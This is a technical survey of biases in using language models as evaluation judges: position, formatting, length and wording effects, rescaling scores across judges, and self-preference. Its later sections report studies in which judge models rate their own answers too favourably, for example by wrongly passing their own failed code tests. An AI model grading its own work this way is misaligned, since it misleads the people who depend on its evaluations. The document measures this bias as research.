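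Random noise alone can't explain why a judge's verdict would change more than 50% of the time when the two answers are swapped. If a judge ignores position and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If it instead ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can exceed 0.5. Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, so a ranking based on this judge's verdicts in a single order would mostly reflect which answers came first. Rates below 50%, such as Llama's and Qwen's, could come from noise, a milder position effect or both.

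Some later judges do better on a simple test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no net preference for either position. But identical answers are easy to call a tie, and position may still matter when the answers differ. Soumik also gave Claude Sonnet 4 real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. In total, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties, though the judge may have called some of them ties both times.

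Counting conflicts as ties also loses information. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gave no credit for a tie. The drop would be smaller on a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win.

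### What averaging the two orders leaves behind

Even when it sees each pair of answers in both orders, a judge with a strong position effect seems worse at telling good answers from bad ones than it is. *OSCAR* derives the size of this distortion by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge's sensitivity, γ, measures how strongly it responds to a difference in quality. Its position effect, β, is positive if it favours the first answer.

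Take an answer that is better than its opponent by x, and write σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The judge prefers this answer with probability σ(γx + β) when it comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second. The average over both orders is

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

If the answers are equally good, m(0) is ½, so averaging has removed the advantage of coming first. To find the judge's apparent sensitivity, convert m(x) to log-odds, ln[m/(1 − m)], and take the slope at x = 0:

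1. The slope of m(x) at zero is γσ(β)[1 − σ(β)].
2. Converting to log-odds divides this by m(0)[1 − m(0)], which is ¼. The result is 4γσ(β)[1 − σ(β)].
3. Let D be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer minus the share in which it picks the second. Then σ(β) = (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(β) = (1 − D)/2.
4. Substituting these gives an apparent sensitivity of γ(1 − D²).

For example, a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the true value. Suppose γ is 1 and one answer is better by 0.5. Without a position effect, the judge would prefer the better answer 62% of the time. With the effect, the judge prefers it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%.

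If one judge grades every pair in both orders, this distortion shrinks the gaps between candidates but doesn't reverse them, because m(x) still rises with x. The smaller gaps are harder to detect. In this model, with independent verdicts, a judge with D = 0.8 needs about 2.8 times (1/0.36) as many prompts to separate two close candidates as an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity. The distortion also matters to anyone who weights judges by their fitted sensitivity.

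*OSCAR* compares the sensitivity of 15 judges estimated without a position term to their sensitivity estimated with one. The ratio closely followed the predicted 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. After averaging both orders, Llama 4 Scout still had only 54% of its corrected sensitivity.

The remedy is to record which answer came first and estimate β along with the candidates' strengths. On MT-Bench verdicts from 20 judges, the model without β ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding β reversed them, and the order of all six candidates then matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. The candidates date from 2023, but any close pair could be misordered in the same way when a ranking combines several judges with different position effects, especially if some candidates appear first more often than others.

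### Length and formatting

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024, corrects only for length. Soumik's more recent results suggest that formatting can matter more than length, and that judges differ in the lengths they prefer.

Soumik tested formatting by giving each judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points. The length test paired an answer with a version padded to nearly three times its length without new facts. The formatting and length scores in the table are the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the Markdown or padded version minus the share in which it preferred the other. The last two columns show agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs, first with a minimal prompt and then with a combined correction, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria and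 runs each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Markdown | Padding | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4o would therefore remove most of the advantage a candidate gets from heavy formatting, so the ranking could change even if the two judges agreed completely about content. Good taste alone doesn't explain the preference for Markdown. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

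Soumik compared nine strategies, including the minimal prompt, and none worked best for every judge. The combined correction clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, but made no measurable difference to Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini Pro's Markdown score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49, so a good deal of the bias remained. No strategy consistently reduced the effect of length.

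A more direct test is to strip the formatting from all the stored answers and grade them again. To test for length bias, one can compare a candidate's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate where it is shorter. A difference doesn't prove bias, because longer answers can be more complete. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

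### Rewording the grading prompt

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the same instruction. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The judges also saw the same wording twice. The study measured how much lower each judge's agreement with itself was across wordings than across repeats, which removes the noise in the same way as the formula for judge swaps above.

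| Task | Average agreement lost by rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

The researchers treated losses under 2 points as unimportant. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, and after the researchers accounted for this, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points. Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, because a judge's rating can change in more ways on it. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

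A noisy judge can appear less sensitive to wording than it is, because it has less agreement to lose. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent drop in agreement from rewording also shrank, from 20.6 points to 12.4. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. The Haiku result also matters for judge swaps, because running the new judge through different software can change its verdicts.

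JudgeSense measures changes in individual verdicts, not in rankings. Regrading the stored answers with a second version of the prompt and comparing the results would show whether a ranking depends on the wording. In Yagubyan's experiment, switching to an equivalent prompt changed even the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### When the ranking depends on the baseline

Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose each of these preferences holds in 60% of comparisons. The ranking then depends entirely on which model is the baseline:

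| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

In a round-robin tournament, where every candidate meets every other, all three have an average win rate of 50%. This replaces an arbitrary winner with a tie, but it doesn't reveal a true order because none exists.

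*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, using judges that are now outdated. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when all three candidates were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whatever the candidates.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among 20 candidates. The ranking still changed with the baseline, which can happen without a cycle. One candidate can beat the baseline by a wider margin than a second candidate does and still lose to that second candidate head to head.

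A round-robin tournament scored with the Bradley-Terry model raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. The improvement is modest for about ten times as many pairings. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer pairings because it matches a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 this way takes five pairings and gives nearly the same result.

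### How few comparisons decide the lead

A lead may depend on only a few prompts. If two candidates have answered the same n prompts and the leader's win rate is higher by g, the leader has g × n more wins than its rival. Removing one prompt that the leader won and its rival lost reduces this difference by one.

Awuni and colleagues found that the median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 percentage points in May 2026. On 805 instructions, that is 8.8 net wins, so dropping nine instructions that favour the higher-ranked model, or 1.1% of the benchmark, would reverse a typical pair. These counts are approximate because AlpacaEval uses probabilities instead of simple wins and adjusts them for length. At the flip rate in Yagubyan's experiment, about 109 of 805 verdicts would be minority verdicts.

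This check removes the prompts that most favour the leader, one at a time, until the lead disappears. If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model with many opponents, the model needs refitting after each removal, because the opponents' strengths also change. The result is a worst case, not the probability that the lead is due to chance. Reading the few prompts that decide the lead is quick and may reveal a damaged answer or a verdict that the software misread.

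### The order of checks

The best first check is for unreadable verdicts, which the program in Yang and colleagues' experiment counted as votes for answer A. The next step is to measure noise, because the later checks are hard to interpret without that measurement. Each check should cover both judges, since a fault in either one can reorder the candidates.

| Check | What to do | Sign of a problem |
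|---|---|---|
| 1. Unreadable verdicts | Count them for each judge and candidate | One judge or candidate has many more, or the program turns them all into wins for one side |
| 2. Noise | Have both judges grade the same answers again | Repeats reverse about as many pairs of candidates as the swap does |
| 3. Answer order | Show every pair in both orders | The winner changes in more than half of pairs, or the first answer wins far more than half the time |
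| 4. Formatting and length | Regrade without formatting; separate prompts by which answer is longer | A lead disappears with the formatting, or exists only where the leader's answer is longer |
| 5. Prompt wording | Regrade with an equivalent prompt | Rewording reverses more pairs of candidates than a repeat does |
| 6. Baseline | Use a second baseline or a round-robin tournament | Candidates change places when the baseline changes |
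| 7. Decisive prompts | Remove the prompts that most favour the leader | The lead disappears after a handful of removals |

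## Putting judges' scores on a common scale

Two judges can agree on which answers are better but use the scoring scale differently. This can change the model ranking, depending on how their use of the scale differs.

### Shift, spread and bend

Suppose that whenever one judge scores an answer y, another scores it f(y), where f increases with y. Both judges then rank the answers in the same order.

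| Difference | Formula | Example | Effect on average scores when each judge grades every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | f(y) = y + a | Every score is one point lower | Order stays the same |
| Spread | f(y) = a + by, with b > 0 | Every gap is half as wide | Order stays the same |
| Bend | Any other rising curve | Scores near the top are squeezed together | Order can change |

Shifting a judge's scores or changing their spread turns every candidate's average, m, into a + bm, with the same a and b, so the ranking stays the same. A nonlinear bend can change the ranking, because the average of the bent scores depends on how a candidate's scores are distributed as well as on their average.

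In the following example, two models each answer two prompts. Judge 2 gives a 4 where Judge 1 gives a 3, an 8 where Judge 1 gives a 6, and a 9 where Judge 1 gives a 10.

| | Model A's answers | A's average | Model B's answers | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 | 3 and 10 | 6.5 | B |
| Judge 2 | 8 and 8 | 8 | 4 and 9 | 6.5 | A |

Both judges rank B's good answer first, A's two answers tied behind it, and B's poor answer last, but they space the scores differently. Judge 1 scores B's good answer 4 points above A's answers and B's poor answer 3 points below them, so B has the higher total. Judge 2 scores the good answer only 1 point above and the poor one 4 points below, so A has the higher total.

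When two candidates have answered the same prompts, counting their answers at or above each score shows whether a nonlinear rescaling that keeps scores in order could reverse their ranking. If A has at least as many answers as B at or above every score, no such rescaling can put B ahead. Here A has more answers at 6 or above, but B has more at 10, so the ranking depends on the rescaling.

When answers are marked pass or fail, a judge that scores every answer higher or lower by the same amount can change the ranking. If answers pass at 6, Judge 1 passes both of A's answers and one of B's. A judge one point harsher gives A 5 and 5 and B 2 and 9, so A passes nothing and B ranks first. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reduces five scores, each from 1 to 5, to a single pass or fail. One of its five judges, Gemma 4 31B, gave a higher average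 than the other judges on each of the five scores. A lenient judge like this most helps candidates with many answers just below the pass mark.

### How judges use the scale in practice

Judges' scores often pile up at the top. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 2,284 answers from six benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. No formula can separate two answers that both got a 5. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs of answers in which the preferred one was known. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher only 50.1% of the time, partly because ties were common.

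Judges may also compress the whole scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' essay scores with human scores and found that for each one-point rise in the human score, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Noise in the human scores also lowers these figures, but one human rater's scores rose by about 0.50 points for each point of another's, so noise doesn't explain all of the compression.

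Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for the same effect in a preregistered study of 12 judges. On 977 Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of this gap is a statistical artifact, because an essay with a very high human score is more likely to have had a generous marker. To account for this, Sunkavalli sorted four sets of English essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges' scores with a second rater's. The effect remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last, so a judge's curve on one benchmark is a poor guide to its curve on another.

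The scoring range also affects a judge's scores. Researchers often convert scores from different ranges to a common 0 to 100 scale, which assumes that a judge adjusts its scores in proportion to the range. Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changed the range. After conversion, GPT-5-mini's average on Arena-Hard was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 89.9 with the unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of gradings, which converts to 80 out of 100.

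The scoring range also affects some judges more than others. Moving from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 changed 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's converted scores by more than 10 points, but 38.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. A judge swap should therefore keep the same range. Telling the judge to give excellent answers the maximum score helps more on some tasks than on others. With the 6.2–7.2 range, this instruction cut the share of scores that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard.

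### Averaging judges with different spreads

When several judges grade every candidate and their scores are averaged, judges whose scores are more spread out have more influence on the ranking. In the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues, the Qwen judge's averages for the five models span 0.15 points, while the Claude judge's span 2.69. Averaging the two judges' scores ranks the models in the same order as the Claude judge alone.

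With all five judges, the method of combining them decides second place:

| Method | Top three |
|---|---|
| Average the scores | Gemini, GPT, Claude |
| Centre each judge's scores, then average | Gemini, GPT, Claude |
| Standardise each judge's scores, then average | Gemini, Claude, GPT |
| Average the ranks | Gemini, Claude, GPT |
| Let the judges vote on each pair of models | Gemini, Claude, GPT |

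Three of the five judges score Claude higher than GPT, by 0.03 to 0.25 points. GPT still comes second on the plain average, ahead of Claude, because the GPT judge scores it 0.76 points higher, which outweighs Claude's leads from those three judges.

Giving judges equal influence isn't always better, because a wide spread in a judge's scores may reflect real differences. Standardising stretches the Qwen judge's 0.15-point span to 2.5 standard deviations, almost the same as the Claude judge's 2.6. But with one answer per question, each of the Qwen judge's averages has a 95% margin of error of 0.15 to 0.18, so much of the difference that standardising magnifies may be noise.

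### What each remedy loses

| Remedy | How it works | What it corrects | What it loses | Result in the two-judge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the judge's average score | Shift | Nothing about the gaps, but wide-spread judges still dominate | Judges still disagree |
| Standardising | Centre, then divide by the judge's standard deviation | Shift and spread | The difference between a judge that separates candidates and one that barely does | Judges still disagree |
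| Averaging ranks | Replace each score with its place in the judge's order | Shift, spread and bend | The size of every gap | A and B tie under both judges |
| Pairwise wins | On each prompt, count which candidate scored higher | Shift, spread and bend | The size of every gap; cycles become possible | A and B tie under both judges |

Centring, or subtracting each judge's average score, works only if the judges graded the same candidates. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality, because a judge that graded stronger candidates should have a higher average. Standardised scores and average ranks depend on which other candidates are included, so adding a weak model can change the distance between two strong ones.

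Converting scores to ranks or wins makes the two judges agree by discarding the size of the gaps between scores, which is what they disagreed about. This is reasonable when nobody knows how much better a 10 is than a 6, but not if B's score of 3 marks a dangerous answer, because a narrow loss and a disastrous one then count the same. Reporting the share of very low scores alongside the wins shows how often a model fails that badly.

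A statistical model can keep more of it. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, treats each score as the result of the answer's quality and the judge's severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. For an answer of quality q, a judge of severity s and a criterion of difficulty d,

ln[P(score is c + 1)/P(score is c)] = q − s − d − t_c

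The threshold t_c measures how hard it is to get from mark c to the next one, so the steps on the scale need not be equal. If one judge is harsher than another by one unit, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks are about 0.37 (e⁻¹) times as large. This version of the model uses the same thresholds for every judge, so it corrects for severity but not for one judge spacing the marks differently from the others. A judge that does so will fit the model badly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that poor fit should be treated as information about the raters or the items, not as a reason to keep adjusting the model.

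Another option is to anchor each judge to a set of answers that people have scored. Sunkavalli's judges had an average error of 191 points out of 1,000 on the Portuguese essays. Using 100 anchor essays to correct each judge's shift reduced the error to 160. Correcting spread as well reduced it to 154, but the difference between these two results is too small to be sure of. Matching the full distribution of scores, which can also correct a curved relationship between judges' and people's scores, reduced the error only to 178 because 100 essays were too few to estimate the curve. Most of the error remained under every method because judges disagreed with people about particular essays, which rescaling cannot fix.

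### Old and new judges on one leaderboard

A shift does affect the ranking when the judge changes partway through a leaderboard's life, and a newer version of the same model is enough to cause one. Sunkavalli measured the change in average score when two versions graded the same Portuguese essays:

| Old version | New version | Change, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
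| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A model that joined a leaderboard just after the move to Sonnet 4.6 would start 133 points behind equally good models already on it.

Adding the average difference between two judges to the harsher judge's scores can fail to put them on a common scale. Suppose the Gemini judge in Zhu and colleagues' study had graded four models on MT-Bench, and the GPT judge then replaced it and graded GPT-5.2. The old scores are 9.88 for Gemini, 9.62 for Claude, 8.58 for Llama and 7.16 for Qwen. GPT-5.2's new score of 8.67 would put it third, but when each judge grades all five models, the Gemini judge ranks it second and the GPT judge ranks it first. The GPT judge scores the other four models 1.54 points lower on average, but adding this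 to 8.67 gives 10.2 on a scale that ends at 10. The correction fails because the difference varies by model, from 1.07 points for Qwen to 1.71 for Claude.

A correction for a judge's leniency on one benchmark may not suit another. Gemini was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench but harsher than average on MindEval.

The reliable way to put scores on a common scale is to have the new judge regrade every candidate's stored answers. This doesn't require access to the old judge, which may no longer be available. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study. If the old answers no longer exist, the old and new scores belong on separate leaderboards.

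Regrading a small fixed set of answers can reveal when a hosted judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays.

### Whether rubrics make judges agree

A rubric avoids some of these problems because the judge never has to choose a number, but judges can still treat candidates differently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that they did when 12 models graded one another.

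The first experiments used criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to decide whether a candidate's code would pass each of 5,685 tests. Each judge's self-preference ratio is the rate at which it wrongly passed criteria that its own answers had failed, divided by the average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

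On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.15. That number is hard to interpret without the error rates behind it:

| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Rate for unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38.0%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38.0%) | 22.3% | 1.71 |

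GPT-5 and Haiku miss the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is almost twelve times as high because it misses far fewer of other models' failures. The gap between a judge's miss rates for its own failures and for others' is also larger for GPT-5, at 36 percentage points against 16, but the effect on a leaderboard is smaller. GPT-5 fails few tests, so its 128 mistakes raise its own score by only 2.3 points out of 100, compared with 0.4 points for the average unrelated model. Haiku's mistakes raise its own score by 7.0 points and the others' by 4.6. Counting only these errors, GPT-5 gains 1.8 points on its rivals and Haiku gains 2.4.

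The ratio might also be high because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B, with wide margins of error. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the twentyfold figure.

HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. They measured how far each judge's scores differed from this reference, then subtracted the judge's average difference to correct for scoring high or low overall. Gemma 3 4B still scored its own answers 10.9 points too high on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 scored its own 4.6 points too high. Other judges favored their own answers little or not at all, and Llama 4 Maverick scored its own 0.2 points too low.

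A narrow spread of scores probably accounts for part of Gemma's 10.9 points. GPT-5 leads Gemma 3 4B by 23.5 points in the reference scores, and the Gemma judge almost erases this lead by also lowering GPT-5's score by 12.5. Any judge with a narrow enough spread would do the same. But it would also raise the two Llama models, which are weaker still, and the Gemma judge raises them by only 0.5 and 1.6 points. A narrow spread can't explain GPT-5's bonus, because GPT-5 is the strongest candidate and a narrow spread would lower its score.

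The type of criterion mattered too. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger on those that deduct points.

Pombal and colleagues had nine open models judge answers against the same IFEval criteria in three formats: a rubric, a single overall score, and a choice between two answers. Self-preference was clearly worst in the pairwise format and about equal in the other two. The researchers suggest that a judge may find it easier to recognise and favour its own answer when a rival's is next to it.

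Pairwise comparison avoids differences in shift, spread and bend between judges' scales, but so does grading each answer separately and then counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Separate grading produces more ties, especially with judges that give most answers the top mark.

### How much of a verdict comes from the stated criteria

Judges can also give the same marks on each criterion but combine them differently into an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges, now outdated, compare Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They used regression to test how well the five marks predicted that verdict.

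| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

These figures overstate how far the judges strayed from the rubric. The judges were instructed to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task at hand, so a regression with one set of weights for all the prompts could not fully explain the verdicts even if a judge followed the instructions. The software also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a score, which happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores, depending on the set-up, and 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's.

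Feuer and colleagues found that the criteria explained almost all of the variation after they converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, and they conclude that the conversion hides uncertainty. It does hide disagreement on single prompts, but averaging hundreds of verdicts per candidate would remove much of that disagreement from the scores under any scoring method. Most correlations between the marks for different criteria were also above 0.93, so almost any weighting of them would have produced a similar ranking.

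When candidates get different marks on the criteria, the weights given to those criteria can decide the winner. A benchmark can keep the weights the same for every judge by asking the judge only for a mark on each criterion and calculating the total with fixed weights, as HealthBench does.

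## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge may rank its own answers first because they are the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the other models' answers. The seven other judges also ranked Opus highest overall, so much of this preference could be due to the quality of its answers.

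A judge shows self-preference only when it favours its own answers more than their quality warrants. To measure this, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with people's scores isn't enough to show self-preference, because a lenient judge would score every answer higher than people do, including its own.

### Separating self-preference from quality and leniency

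Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with both problems in a single regression. In simplified form, the score that judge j gives an answer is

score = a(j) + b(j) × human score + g(j) × own + f(j) × family + error

Here a(j) is the judge's leniency, and b(j) is how strongly its scores follow the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so g(j) is the judge's self-preference. The family term measures the same preference for other models from the judge's developer line. For example, if a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if a model outside its family wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

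The b(j) term prevents a false alarm with weak judges that use a narrow range of scores, such as the Qwen judge on MT-Bench.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on up to six criteria, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then judged the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness.

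These models are now outdated, but the size of the effect is still useful to know. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that self-preference was about as large as a 0.02 difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bias of that size could determine which of the two ranked higher.

The method depends on the human scores, which were noisy. The three raters' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, partly because most answers got high marks. Because of this noise, the regression removes only part of the real difference in quality, so a judge whose answers are better can seem to favour itself. g(j) can also include preferences of the judge that people don't share. However, adjusting for the length of the answers made almost no difference, and neither did replacing the human scores with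 the average from judges in other families.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the need for human scores. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For questions that exactly one of the two models got right, the researchers calculated two figures:

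- The legitimate self-preference ratio: when the judge chose its own answer, how often was that answer correct?
- The harmful self-preference propensity: when the judge's own answer was wrong, how often did it choose it anyway?

On mathematics problems that only one of the two models answered correctly, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices for its own answer were correct, but it also chose its own answer in about 86% of the cases where it was wrong. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that the judge alone is right on 200 questions and its opponent alone is right on 8. If the judge chooses its own answer on 196 of the 200 and 7 of the 8, then 196 of its 203 choices for itself are correct (97%), but it also chooses 7 of its 8 wrong answers (88%). On a leaderboard, it would have 203 wins instead of the 200 it deserved.

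Models that were better at the tasks also chose their own wrong answers more often. The trend was clear in mathematics and knowledge but weaker in programming.

The second figure still doesn't prove self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may be a poor judge of any answer to it, and might accept another model's mistake as readily as its own.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

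Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this alternative explanation directly:

1. Find the questions where the judge's answer was wrong and an opponent's was right. For open-ended tasks, three other models decide by majority which answer is worse.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
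3. Find another model that also got the same question wrong.
4. Put that model's wrong answer in place of the judge's, keep the opponent's right answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the wrong one.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first. Whatever remains is the advantage that a wrong answer gets when the judge wrote it.

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 points higher than the 34.1% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower average probability than other models' wrong answers, 32.9% compared with 37.6%.

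The paper describes its main figure, 89.6%, in two conflicting ways. The abstract says that 51% of the earlier results remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6%" of the self-preference, which suggests that most of it survived the test. The introduction says that the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it, which means that most of it disappeared. The results table supports the introduction. The average reduction is 89.55% across 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the four for summarisation. Of all 54 combinations, 28 remain significant.

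Across those 50 combinations, the average was 39% before the correction and 4.8 points after it. The 39% is mostly an error rate, since a judge that guessed at random would choose its own wrong answer 50% of the time, so the drop does not mean that 90% of self-preference is an illusion.

The larger models kept more of their self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B's advantage for its own wrong answers was 20.0 points in mathematics, 19.3 in knowledge and 10.3 in programming. Llama 3.3 70B had an advantage of 23.3 points in knowledge but none in mathematics. Current judges are stronger than any of these models, so the 4.8-point average may understate their self-preference.

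The replacement answers may not be a fair match, because a strong model's mistakes could be more convincing than a weaker model's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only replacements from models of similar overall ability. Both checks gave consistent results, though with wider margins of error.

The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out long reasoning before they choose. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own mistakes less often when they did this. Roytburg and colleagues used the replacement answers as a control and found that reasoning had mixed effects, with some Qwen judges favouring themselves more when they reasoned first.

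### Twenty judges and equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers over others of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

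Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded how often the judge chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, the judge also compared equally good answers from two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target. They subtracted the rate at which the judge chose the target's answer both times from the rate at which it chose its own.

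| | Choosing its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat, the highest | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, near zero | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

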